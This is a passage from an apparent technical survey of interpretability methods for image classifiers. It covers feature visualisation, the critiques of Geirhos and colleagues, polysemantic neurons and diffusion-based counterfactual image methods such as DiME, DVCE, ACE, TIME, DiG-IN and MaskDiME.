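When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and then the noise, the class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images became less natural. The most natural-looking images are therefore far from the ones that excite the unit most, although the method's name and usual description suggest a maximum. Because the magnitudes are fixed, every image also contains the same total amount of fine detail. For a unit that detects a dense grid, the method can concentrate that detail in one place but can't add more than the average photograph has. Fel and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem,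 which matters for finding biases because showing a spurious feature may require an image with an unnatural spectrum.

### VITAL: matching real images

Instead of maximising the response, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference images. The references are random pictures of a class or, for a unit inside the network, the image patches that excite it most.

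The program sorts the activations before comparing them. Suppose a channel has the activations 4, 0, 5 and 6 at four positions of the candidate image, while in the references the sorted values are typically 0, 0, 1 and 6. The program pairs the values by rank, 0 with 0, 4 with 0, 5 with 1 and 6 with 6, and reduces the average squared difference, which here is 8. Doing so weakens two of the candidate's three strong responses. Plain maximisation would have raised all four activations, which is one reason it tends to fill an image with copies of the same eye or feather.

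For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by its relevance to the unit, which they compute with layer-wise relevance propagation. Without this step, the picture for a unit that detects birds' beaks might include grass, since grass appears in many photographs of birds.

The results look much more like real objects. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, was tested on images made for ResNet-50. It ranked the right class first for 67 per cent of the VITAL images and 13 per cent of the MACO images, compared with 69 per cent of real photographs. ResNet-50 itself assigned nearly all of the VITAL images to the class whose score they were meant to raise, but only 29 per cent of the MACO images, so a search can evidently raise one class score while raising another even more. Görgün and colleagues concede that their images still fall short of photographs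 and that every method they tested, including their own, fails on complex spatial arrangements.

VITAL loses much of the original argument for synthesising images, however, because it again mixes features that cause a response with features that only occur alongside them. In its standard form for classes, it minimises a quantity that includes only the activations in earlier layers, not the class score. Suppose a network detects sky in a middle layer but doesn't use it to classify an image as "freight car". If most reference photographs contain sky, the VITAL image will tend to contain it too. The image shows which features the network detects in the class's photographs, which is useful, but not which of them affect the class score. The relevance weights address this for inner units, and Görgün and colleagues also tried them on classes, but the image then inherits any errors the attribution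 method makes.

### Do visualisations and photographs excite the same units?

Feature visualisation is supposed to explain how a network processes ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They argued that if a synthesised image represents what "cat" means to a network, it should activate roughly the same units across the layers as photographs of cats do.

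They applied the 2017 visualisation method to Inception-V1 and visualised the class outputs, because it is known what those units should respond to. At each layer they computed the rank correlation between the activations for a visualisation and for photographs of the same class. They then rescaled the result so that 1 is the typical correlation between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the typical correlation between photographs of different classes. Suppose two cat photographs correlate at 0.6 in some layer, and a cat and an aeroplane at 0.2. A cat visualisation that correlates with cat photographs at 0.2 then scores 0.

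In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that a picture made to represent cats was about as unlike photographs of cats as photographs of flowers or pizzas are. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues allow that this may not matter in the earliest layers, because a synthetic image can have odd colours and edges and still show the right object. It is harder to dismiss in the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. The backgrounds of the photographs cannot explain it either, because the top of the scale is defined by pairs of photographs of the same class, and their backgrounds also differ. The result covers one network from the 2010s and one visualisation method. VITAL would probably do better, but it optimises images to match the activations of real photographs,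 so a good score would be weaker evidence in its case.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations almost at will without noticeably changing how it classifies photographs.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, even with a perfect search, no method that reports only where a unit's response is highest and lowest can guarantee much about its response to other inputs. In their setup, the search returns the exact maximum and minimum along with the inputs that produce them, and the user then has to predict the response to some other input.

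One input is enough to see the difficulty. Let x run from 0 to 1, and suppose the search reports a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. Two functions that fit are:

- one that creeps up to 0.01 by x = 0.99 and then shoots up to 1;
- one that shoots up to 0.99 by x = 0.01 and then creeps up to 1.

At x = ½ the first is about 0.005 and the second about 0.995, so any prediction is wrong by nearly a half for at least one of them. A user who ignores the visualisation and always guesses the midpoint between minimum and maximum is never wrong by more than a half. The theorem is that nobody can improve on that guess in the worst case. A companion result is that the user can't even tell reliably whether the response is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

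Both functions rise steadily and consist of straight pieces, so knowing that a unit has these properties doesn't help. Knowing that it belongs to a neural network, or that its response is convex, doesn't help either. Even different linear scores can have the same visualisations once they have two inputs. The two freight-car classifiers from the first section, f = b + 3g − 2 and h = 3b + g − 2, both reach their maximum of 2 for a car covered in graffiti and their minimum of −2 for an empty picture. Perfect visualisations of the two would be identical, although f accepts the graffitied wall without a car and h rejects it.

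The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that a misleading function exists, not that training tends to produce one, and the responses of real units may mostly weaken as an image departs from the one that excites them most. The theorem also excludes functions that provably change slowly enough, for which the user can at least tell which extreme is nearer. Finally, it assumes a user who knows nothing about the world, whereas a person who sees a picture of a dog's ear can guess that other dogs' ears will also excite the unit. That guess is often good, but it depends largely on the person's knowledge of dogs, and the person would make the same guess if the unit responded to something that merely looks like an ear.

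Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for forming hypotheses, though not for confirming them, and they advise researchers to look at real examples alongside the pictures. Olah and colleagues had similarly written in 2017 that feature visualisation would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. I think the test on Inception-V1 is the more damaging of the two results, since it concerns a network that people had actually trained and studied, but neither result rules out using the method to form hypotheses. For example, a picture that suggests "graffiti" is useful if somebody then tests the classifier on cars with and without graffiti.

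### Units with several meanings

Representing a unit with one picture also assumes that the unit responds to only one kind of thing. Suppose a unit's response is the larger of c and 0.9k, where c measures how much an image looks like a cat's face and k measures how much it looks like the front of a car. The image that maximises the response is a cat's face, so a search that finds it doesn't show that the unit responds almost as strongly to cars.

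*Feature Visualization* found a neuron much like this in Inception-V1, which responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. To reveal such mixtures, the article generates several images at once and adds a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. The term measures how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds together to each image, and penalises images with similar measurements. The varied images also help correct mistakes about ordinary units. A single image for one neuron showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. But some of the varied images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture was the better guess. This fits the photographs that excited the neuron, which included a spoon with a fur-like surface. However, rewarding differences can also add things to the images that are unrelated to the unit.

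Researchers call units with several apparently unrelated meanings *polysemantic*. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron. In 2023 Anthropic used the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars to argue that neurons aren't natural units for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that learn to split activations into directions that are easier to interpret. But a picture of such a direction also depends on how well the autoencoder splits the activations.

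In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to build the original case for superposition, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He blames the confusion in Inception-V1 on flaws in its design, made worse by weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after he retrained it at the same size and on the same data with ordinary improvements to the architecture. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, and larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If this holds up, one picture per unit is a better summary of a well-designed network than the older examples suggested. The result doesn't obviously answer Geirhos and colleagues, whose visualisations failed in the early and middle layers, because Cammarata's complaint is mainly about the late ones.

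Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and much of its recent evidence comes from language models. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in one of them, Qwen3-32B, have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately, though the figure depends on how many weak responses are included. He explains most of the remaining mixtures as neurons that began with one meaning and acquired a related one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

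Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are somewhat more cautious in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Most neurons in the model they examined had a single dominant role, but some were polysemantic. Their AI agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus, which amounts to activation maximisation without a gradient. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that the companion study's figures on how few neurons matter at a time come from one model. Across 23 models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of neurons overall.

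Anthropic researchers have also moved back towards neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron in a language model fire and what it adds to the output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" for two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Activation maximisation searches only for inputs that make a neuron fire, so for a neuron like this it could return either subject, or a mixture of both, and miss the neuron's consistent effect on the output.

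## Counterfactual images: changing a photograph until the decision changes

A counterfactual image explains one decision through the difference between a photograph and a slightly altered version that gets another label. Classic feature visualisation explains a unit without reference to any particular photograph. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, compare counterfactual explanations to the way people justify their own judgements, for example by saying that they would have called a horse a zebra if it had had stripes.

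The main advantage over a heat map is that the new picture has to show what visual evidence would change the decision, as *FiRe* (2026) explains, so the viewer no longer has to guess whether colour, texture or shape mattered. In an example from DiG-IN, CLIP, used as a classifier by comparing pictures with class names, labelled 14 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. When Augustin and colleagues altered some of these photographs until CLIP classified them as viaducts, the shape of the arches changed. A heat map could have highlighted the arches without showing that their shape mattered.

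The second advantage is that a counterfactual image gives a prediction about one other picture, which anyone with access to the classifier can check by running it on that picture. Credits in a saliency map, as Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted them, imply nothing about any other picture. However, running the classifier on the new picture confirms only that the whole change was enough. It doesn't establish which part of the change mattered, or whether the same change would work on another photograph.

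Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, tested their conclusions on real people. In their counterfactual images for a face classifier, many of the changes from "young" to "old" included a frown. They photographed one person before and after frowning, in the same surroundings, and the label changed. Other images suggested that the classifier treated high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of smiling. It labelled someone with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't, and red make-up raised its confidence. These are only a few photographs, but they are better evidence than the counterfactual images that suggested them, because nothing in them came from an image generator.

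### The search problem, and why it fails in pixel space

For a classifier f, a photograph x and a target class y′, a counterfactual image is the solution x′ of

minimise D(x′, x) subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ M,

where D is a distance between images and M is the set of natural-looking images. The quantity λ · L(f(x′), y′) + D(x′, x) from the first section turns the condition on the label into a penalty and leaves out M altogether. In practice, a program that fails to change the label tries again with a larger λ. Nobody has a formula for M, so the methods below differ mainly in what they use instead.

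The choice of D also affects the explanation, as it did for the graffitied freight car. Jeanneret and colleagues altered photographs of faces and found that measuring distance by the sum of the absolute changes gave small, local edits, while the straight-line distance gave broader ones. They leave the choice to the user, since an attribute such as age affects more of a face than a smile does.

Someone also has to choose the target class. With two classes there is only one alternative, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Jeanneret and colleagues consider it unsound to choose a target without prior information, because an ImageNet classifier also uses the object's context. Researchers usually choose a similar class, such as another breed of dog.

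If the search runs directly on the pixels, it tends to find an adversarial change. Oueslati and colleagues point out that it can collapse into a standard attack, which takes a single step of size η:

x′ = x − η · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y′)).

The search returns such a change because it keeps the picture closer to the original than a visible change would. The invisible change in the first section alters 150,000 inputs by about 0.0013 each, which puts the new picture at a straight-line distance of about 0.5 from the original. Suppose that painting over a patch of graffiti would also change the decision. If the patch measures 40 by 40 pixels and each of its 4,800 colour values changes by 0.3, the distance is about 21. The sum of absolute changes is also smaller for the invisible change, at about 200 compared with 1,440. Both pictures have the new label, so a larger λ doesn't help, and the search correctly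 returns the nearer picture even though it is useless to a person.

### Earlier generators and robust classifiers

One solution is to search only among pictures that an image generator can produce. Before diffusion models, researchers mostly used variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs). Both turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The search adjusts this code instead of the pixels, so fine-grained noise is hard to produce.

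The weakness of these methods was their generators. Autoencoders tend to produce blurry pictures, and GANs are often unstable to train, as Oueslati and colleagues note. DiVE, one of the autoencoder methods, changed faces so much at 256 by 256 pixels that a face-recognition network matched only 36 per cent of the results with the original person, according to figures collected by Jeanneret and colleagues. A method built on StyleGAN2, a GAN known for its realistic faces, gave impressive results for small sets of similar classes, such as bird species. But it needed a new generator for every classifier, and its developers didn't show that it worked on a collection as varied as ImageNet.

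The other solution was to change the classifier. Training on adversarial examples produces a *robust* classifier, which is hard to mislead with small changes to the pixels. Its gradients follow visible features more closely, so even a plain search over pixels can add recognisable stripes or fur. A 2022 method called SVCE does this within a fixed distance of the photograph. However, robust classifiers are less accurate, and few people would choose one in practice. A counterfactual image made for a robust classifier doesn't explain the ordinary classifier that people use instead.

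### Three ways to get a gradient from a diffusion model

Diffusion models removed much of the difficulty with image quality. The usual procedure adds enough noise to the photograph to erase details but not the overall layout, then removes the noise in steps, nudging the picture towards the target class at each one. The nudge requires a gradient from the classifier, but an ordinary classifier is trained on clean pictures, so its gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. Training another classifier on noisy pictures would solve this, but the resulting images would then explain that classifier instead of the original.

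**DiME**, the first of these methods, shows the classifier a clean picture at every step. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, start from the current noisy picture z, run the diffusion model all the way to a clean picture x, and compute the gradient there. The quantity to reduce combines the classifier's error with differences from the original photograph. They then need the gradient with respect to z. Calculating it backwards through the whole chain would take too much memory, so they use the blending formula z = √a·x + √(1−a)·ε, which gives

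∇_z L ≈ (1/√a) · ∇ₓL.

At a = 0.25, for example, DiME doubles the gradient from the clean picture. This approximation takes little computation, but producing the clean pictures takes a lot. DiME starts with 60 steps of noise to remove, and each step requires a run through all the steps that remain, so one counterfactual takes about 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps.

**DVCE**, from Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, estimates the clean picture in one step. The diffusion model predicts the noise ε̂ in z, and solving the blending formula gives

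x̂ = (z − √(1−a)·ε̂) / √a.

The classifier takes x̂ as input, and the gradient passes back through a single run of the diffusion model. The program rescales the classifier's gradient and the gradient of the distance to fixed lengths. This rescaling allowed the same settings to work for different photographs and classifiers, whereas an earlier method, adapted for comparison, needed tuning for each image.

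The denoised estimate wasn't enough for ordinary classifiers. With a standard vision transformer, the picture hardly changed, much as in an adversarial attack. So DVCE still uses a robust classifier to help. It takes the robust classifier's gradient and, if this is more than 30 degrees from the gradient of the classifier under study, projects it onto the cone of directions within 30 degrees of that gradient. For example, if the classifier under study has the gradient (1, 0) and the robust one has (0, 1), the search moves in the direction (0.87, 0.5). This still raises the target score of the classifier under study, as it does whenever the two gradients are less than 120 degrees apart.

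The result is much easier to interpret, but it is less clear which classifier it explains. The robust classifier's part of the step is shorter than the other part (0.5 against 0.87), but it may account for most of the visible change, because the other part alone changed almost nothing visible. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues hoped to replace the robust classifier with another way of cleaning the gradient.

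Twenty people also judged images that DVCE, SVCE and the adapted method produced for a robust classifier, which needed no assistant. They found the changes meaningful in 62.0 per cent of the DVCE images, 48.4 per cent of the SVCE images and 38.7 per cent of the adapted method's images. But they considered only 34.7 per cent of the DVCE images realistic, compared with 52.2 per cent for the adapted method, whose images often differed greatly from the original photograph.

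**ACE**, the method behind the frown experiment, runs an adversarial attack with a diffusion model in front of the classifier. Let F(x′) be the picture that results from adding a little noise to x′ and removing it again. ACE minimises

L(f(F(x′)), y′) + λ · D(x′, x).

The classifier receives only the cleaned image, F(x′), so a change to x′ helps alter the decision only if it survives the cleaning, which removes most fine adversarial noise. For small photographs of faces, the cleaning takes 5 denoising steps, few enough to calculate the exact gradient through all of them. The attack takes 50 rounds.

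Cleaning can also alter parts of the picture that are irrelevant to the decision, such as the hair when the aim is to add a smile. ACE therefore compares the result with the photograph, keeps the regions that changed most, and restores everything else. A second pass of the diffusion model blends the two parts. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) object in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that the classifier plays no part in this pass, so the label could in principle change back. This was rare on faces, where at least 95 per cent of ACE's attempts succeeded.

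### TIME: predictions without gradients

A company that offers a classifier online may let customers submit pictures and read the labels without giving them the network's weights. None of the methods described so far would work in that case. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) presents a method called TIME that needs only pictures and the labels the classifier gives them.

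TIME adds new words to Stable Diffusion's vocabulary. A text-to-image model represents each word of a prompt as a list of numbers, and such a list can be learned for an invented word from example pictures. TIME first learns a word for the general look of the data set, such as close-ups of faces. It then learns one word per class from the pictures that the classifier put in that class, whatever their true labels. To explain a decision, TIME finds the noise that would reproduce the photograph when the prompt contains the word for its current class. It then generates the picture again from that noise, with the word for the target class in the prompt. If the classifier's label doesn't change, TIME tries again with more noise or a stronger influence of the prompt.

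Learning the words takes hours, while training a diffusion model for the data set takes days, but the words are less closely tied to the classifier. A word learned from all the pictures the classifier labels "freight car" will include whatever those pictures have in common, so if most of them show a bright sky, the word may also add a bright sky to the edited photograph. VITAL has the same problem when it matches reference photographs. Running the classifier on the final picture would confirm that the label changed, but it wouldn't show whether the sky contributed to the change.

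### DiG-IN's universal counterfactuals

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, two of whom had worked on DVCE, wanted a method for any classifier of natural images that needed neither a robust assistant nor a diffusion model trained for each data set. They call the results universal visual counterfactual explanations. The procedure relies on a deterministic way of running Stable Diffusion, in which the same starting noise and text always give the same picture. The finished picture is therefore a function of the noise and the text, and a program can adjust both.

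1. **Caption.** A vision-language model describes the photograph, always in the form "an image of a dog at the beach", with the class name followed by the background.
2. **Inversion.** The program looks for starting noise that reproduces the photograph from this caption. A first estimate usually gives a poor copy. Stable Diffusion also makes a second noise prediction at each step, from an empty prompt, and uses the difference between the two predictions to strengthen the effect of the text. The program adjusts the numbers that represent the empty prompt, separately for each step, until the copy is nearly perfect.
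3. **Mask.** While it generates a picture, Stable Diffusion computes how strongly each word influences each region. The regions that respond to the class name give a rough location for the object. The program picks five points there and passes them to a segmentation model, which outlines the object.
4. **New class name.** The program replaces the original class name in the caption with the target, so that "dog" becomes "cat". It also reuses the stored word-to-region influences in the early steps, because otherwise even a small change to the text can rearrange the whole picture.
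5. **Joint optimisation.** The program adjusts the starting noise, the text and the empty prompt together, in 20 rounds, to raise the classifier's confidence in the target class while protecting the background.

The fourth step alone often gives an attractive picture, but the classifier has not yet influenced it. In one example, changing "Walker hound" to "redbone" in the caption produced a picture of a dog, but the classifier's confidence in "redbone" was 0.00. The optimisation, which uses the classifier's gradient to determine the final changes, then raised the confidence to 0.99.

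The program computes this gradient exactly, through all 20 denoising steps, and saves memory by recalculating intermediate results as needed. The classifier receives only finished pictures, so it no longer has to handle noisy ones. To protect further against adversarial changes, the program averages the gradient over 16 random crops of the picture with a little noise added. Changes that depend on the exact position of each pixel mostly cancel out, which is also why random shifts help in classic feature visualisation.

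#### The protected background

The final optimisation maximises

log p(y′ | x′) − w₁ · ‖(1 − S) ⊙ (x′ − x)‖² − w₂ · ‖(1 − S̃) ⊙ (z′ − z)‖²,

where p is the classifier's confidence, S is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two pictures pixel by pixel. The last term repeats the comparison for z and z′, the compressed versions of the two pictures that Stable Diffusion works with, using a smaller mask S̃. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how strongly the program protects the background. Changes inside the mask cost nothing.

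Turning a red car into a blue one can require large changes to thousands of pixels. An ordinary distance would penalise these heavily, though a viewer would regard them as a single change. The mask solves this problem by letting the object change colour and shape freely. In the published examples, a church becomes a mosque while its surroundings stay almost the same.

But the mask also hides background biases by design. Suppose a classifier's score for "wolf" is a + 2s − 2.5, where a measures how wolf-like the animal is and s how much snow there is, both from 0 to 1. A wolf in full snow scores 0.5. The nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance lowers a by 0.1 and s by 0.2, which correctly suggests that snow counts twice as much. If the program fully protects the background, it has to lower a by 0.5 to change the label. The picture looks convincing, and the viewer would conclude that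 the classifier relies on the animal.

Graffiti on a freight car is easier to find than snow, grass or water because it lies inside the mask, and they usually lie outside it. With finite weights, the program could still change the background, but only if the gain in confidence outweighs the penalty. A realistic picture that changes only the object is therefore no evidence that the classifier ignores the background. When Augustin and colleagues investigate neurons that may respond to backgrounds, they reverse the mask to protect the object.

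#### The user study and the failures

Augustin and colleagues compared the new images with DVCE's in a study with 30 volunteers. They randomly drew 30 pairs of original and target classes from more than 3,000 counterfactuals between similar ImageNet classes. Participants saw the original photograph, four training pictures of the target class and each method's counterfactual image. The counterfactual images appeared in random order, without the methods' names.

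| Judgement | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| The image is realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| It shows meaningful features of the target class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| It mainly changes the class object | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| It is the better of the two | 18.1% | 59.5% |

The remaining 22.5 per cent of the direct comparisons were neutral. DVCE's figures for realism and meaningful features are close to those in its own study, which suggests that the questions measure something fairly stable. Participants clearly preferred DiG-IN's images, but they were not asked what the classifier would do with another photograph. Under the third question, a change to the background counts as a fault even when the classifier relies on the background. The study also left out every case where either method reached a confidence below 0.8, so it compares the methods only where both succeeded.

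When the method fails, the cause is often a gap in Stable Diffusion's vocabulary or the edit to the caption. A Clumber is a breed of spaniel, but replacing the class name with "Clumber" produced a person because Stable Diffusion doesn't associate the word with dogs. The optimisation restored the background but not the dog. In another case, the edit changed a car's shape considerably, and the optimisation never changed it back because the mask allowed any change within the outline of the original car.

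One of the most practical uses of counterfactual images avoids the vocabulary problem by not changing the class name. Augustin and colleagues took ImageNet photographs that had been counted as errors for EVA02, a classifier that is 90.05 per cent accurate, and altered them until EVA02 gave the official label. The resulting images suggested that most of the supposed errors came from photographs with several objects or from wrong labels in ImageNet, rather than from faults in the classifier.

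### Faster and more local methods

FastDiME, from Weng and colleagues, replaces each of DiME's long inner runs with the one-step estimate that DVCE also uses. Unlike DVCE, it does not pass the gradient back through the diffusion model. The number of denoising steps grows in proportion to the length of the process, T, instead of T², and the method is about 20 times as fast as DiME. At each step it also compares the estimate with the original photograph and restores the regions that have changed little.

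Weng and colleagues use this speed for a different kind of counterfactual. They note that an ordinary counterfactual image of a chest X-ray may alter a pacemaker along with other things, so an expert still has to guess which change mattered. Their program removes only the pacemaker, and they measure how much the diagnostic classifier's confidence changes. To test the procedure, they train classifiers on data in which 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the positive cases contain the suspected feature, and check whether removing it affects the more biased classifiers more. The method isolates one cause much better than an ordinary counterfactual image does, but it requires someone who already suspects the pacemaker and has labelled examples of it.

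Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report that their method, *MaskDiME*, runs at 2.5 times the speed of FastDiME and over 30 times that of DiME. When they replaced DiME's inner runs with the one-step estimate and changed nothing else, the flip rate (the share of attempts that change the decision) fell from 97.2 to 55.2 per cent on smiles. Multiplying the gradient by eight raised the flip rate to 100 per cent but left visible artefacts. MaskDiME keeps the stronger gradient but applies it only to selected regions. At every step, it selects the pixels with the largest classifier gradients (the top 5 per cent for smiles and 10 per cent for most other tasks), expands the selection slightly, and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged.

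Guo and colleagues compare their flip rates with those from earlier papers:

| Method | Smile, small photographs of faces | Drive on or slow down, street scenes | Brown horse and zebra, ImageNet | Cougar and cheetah, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ACE (absolute changes) | 97.6% | 99.9% | 47.0% | 77.0% |
| DVCE | – | – | 57.8% | 99.0% |
| TIME | – | 81.8% | – | – |
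| FastDiME | 99.0% | – | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |

Most early methods worked well on faces, where the pictures are alike and the edits small, but struggled with ImageNet. MaskDiME's results suggest that flipping the decision is no longer the difficult part, at least between similar animals. But a flip rate of 100 per cent doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since the version with artefacts also reached it and an adversarial attack can too.

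The masks also share a limitation of saliency maps. MaskDiME chooses which pixels to edit by the size of the gradient, so if the gradient highlights the wrong region, the edit appears there too. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradients can misplace the mask on data sets with many classes. A colour tint or blur over the whole picture would be even harder to reveal, because a program that may alter only a tenth of the pixels can't remove it. Local edits are easier to read only because the method assumes in advance that the cause is local. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) makes this assumption explicit by confining all changes to a region chosen beforehand.

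Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, reduce the preparation needed for a new data set by using large pretrained generators without further training. They also vary the masks to obtain several different counterfactual images for one photograph. This is useful because a classifier may respond to more than one cue, and a single counterfactual may show only the cue that is easiest to change.

C-VCE, from Oueslati and colleagues, changes the classifier's role the most. They build a layer into the diffusion model that predicts named attributes of the picture, such as "smiling" or "young". To make a counterfactual, the user switches one attribute, and the model generates a picture to match. A mask based on gradients keeps the remaining regions close to the original, and the whole process takes a single pass. On faces, C-VCE changed the pixels 31 per cent less than a version of DVCE that works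 on compressed pictures, but its flip rate was slightly lower, at 97.9 per cent against 99.8 per cent.

The user gains control over named concepts, but the picture now mainly shows what the generator has learned about smiling. It explains another classifier only as far as the generator and that classifier agree. Oueslati and colleagues show the consequence by trying to add beards to women's faces, a combination rare in the training data. The DVCE version changed the decision to "beard" in 74.8 per cent of cases, often by adding unconvincing facial hair. C-VCE changed the decision in only 1.3 per cent and mostly left the face as it was. The researchers regard this as an advantage because the picture stays plausible. But it can be a serious drawback for someone looking for biases, because a method that avoids generating bearded women would make it hard to discover that a classifier mishandles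 them.

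## Realistic images found by search: exciting a neuron or dividing two classifiers

A counterfactual image starts from an existing photograph, but Augustin and colleagues also wanted to find mistakes on pictures that nobody has. They argue that a classifier's confident errors often involve kinds of picture missing from its training and test sets, so searching those sets won't reveal them. Other researchers had used image generators to look for such errors, but their prompts combined a class name with attributes from a fixed list, which leaves out whatever its writer didn't think of. Writing a better prompt doesn't solve this either, because anyone who could describe the picture that excites a neuron would already know what the neuron detects.

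Classic feature visualisation doesn't need a dataset or a prompt, but people often can't tell what its images show. Images that look like photographs are easier to interpret, so Augustin and colleagues also searched for images, but used an image generator to produce them.

### The picture as a function of noise and text

At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise ε̂ in the current picture z, which gives an estimate x̂ of the clean picture by the formula that DVCE also uses. A deterministic sampler called DDIM then puts some of the same predicted noise back:

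z′ = √a′ · x̂ + √(1−a′) · ε̂,

where a′ is the next, cleaner level. Take a single number from the picture, with z = 1, a = 0.25 and ε̂ = 0.5. The estimate is x̂ = 1.13, and moving to a′ = 0.64 gives z′ = 0.8 × 1.13 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.21. Other samplers add fresh random noise at this point. DDIM adds none, which is what makes the picture a function of the starting noise and the text.

DiG-IN therefore treats the whole generator as one function G and solves

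maximise −L(G(z, C₁…C_T, ∅₁…∅_T)).

z is now the starting noise, C_t the numbers that represent the prompt at step t, and ∅_t the numbers for the empty prompt. L can be any differentiable quantity computed from the finished picture. Each step has its own C_t and ∅_t, so with 25 steps the program can adjust about three million numbers. After a few updates the numbers for the prompt no longer correspond to any sentence, so the search can reach pictures that are hard to describe in words.

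For disagreement images, the program runs 15 rounds of generating a picture, computing L, and passing the gradient back through all 25 steps. It uses the same random crops and added noise as the class counterfactuals to guard against adversarial changes. Switching to a new task requires only a new L, and the generator doesn't have to be retrained for a new classifier. But the method needs the classifier's gradients, so unlike TIME, it can't be used on a model that only returns labels.

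### Four neurons for water

To visualise a neuron, Augustin and colleagues set L to minus its activation. They studied the last layer before the class scores in SE-ResNet-D 152, an ImageNet network, because neurons there should detect whole objects and materials rather than edges. The vision-language model found the objects in the five training images that activated the neuron most. Stable Diffusion then made eight pictures of each object, and the search started from the object whose pictures had the highest average activation.

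For some neurons this procedure suggested "water", but ordinary generated pictures of water excited them far less than their best training images did. The search then produced images that excited them more than any training image. The images for four such neurons showed different kinds of water, and each strongly excited only the neuron it was made for, so "water" does not adequately describe all four. The search also distinguished a neuron for piles of reddish sand from one for larger chunks. Similarly, it distinguished between neurons for yellow leaves on the ground, withered leaves and green leaves in bushes.

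Augustin and colleagues say that they show one concept per neuron and don't aim for a complete list. The starting prompt probably has a strong influence on which concept they show. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, but the five photographs that activate it most show cats, the search starts from a cat and is unlikely to move away from cats. *Feature Visualization* handled such neurons by generating several images and rewarding differences between them, which DiG-IN doesn't do.

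### Raising one neuron in a real photograph

A *neuron counterfactual* is a photograph edited to raise or lower one neuron's activation, with a mask protecting the class object. Augustin and colleagues took their neurons from Salient ImageNet. For that dataset, people had inspected the most important neurons of a ResNet-50 and labelled each one "core" if it responded to the class object or "spurious" if it responded to something else.

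One of the spurious neurons belonged to the class "fiddler crab". Raising its activation in a photograph of a crab made the sandy background more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. For "prairie chicken", raising or lowering another neuron's activation added or removed dry grass.

Salient ImageNet used a "feature attack", which raises a neuron's activation by changing the pixels directly. It reached higher activations than DiG-IN, but the resulting images were mostly artificial patterns. They also tended to lower the classifier's confidence in the class, although these neurons normally support it. An extreme pattern can evidently excite one neuron but disturb the rest of the network enough to cancel the effect, so the image with the highest activation isn't always the most informative.

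Augustin and colleagues checked the labels with a heat map that shows which regions activate the neuron. For four spurious neurons, between 77 and 86 per cent of the heat lay outside the object, compared with 31 to 50 per cent for four core neurons. They acknowledge that the search inflates these shares because it may change only the background. However, that applies to both groups, and the gap between them is wide.

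Their most convincing test starts from pictures of a different class. It uses combinations of neurons that earlier work had identified as spurious through a principal component analysis of each class's training images. Raising one combination for "great white shark" changed the surface of the water in a picture of a fireboat and in one of an American alligator. The classifier then labelled both "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and nothing in either picture looked like a shark. A heat map on a shark photograph could have marked the water, but it couldn't have shown that the water is enough for that label without a shark.

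### Where two classifiers disagree

For two classifiers with confidences p₁ and p₂ in a class y, DiG-IN maximises

p₁(y | x) − p₂(y | x),

starting from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. Typical examples of the class score badly because both models recognise them.

Augustin and colleagues first tried this on a known difference. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples rely more on shape than ordinary ones do. When the search favoured an adversarially trained vision transformer over an ordinary one, it produced smooth, cartoon-like objects with the right shape and little texture. The ordinary model's confidence dropped to about zero. The reverse search gave richer textures and distorted shapes.

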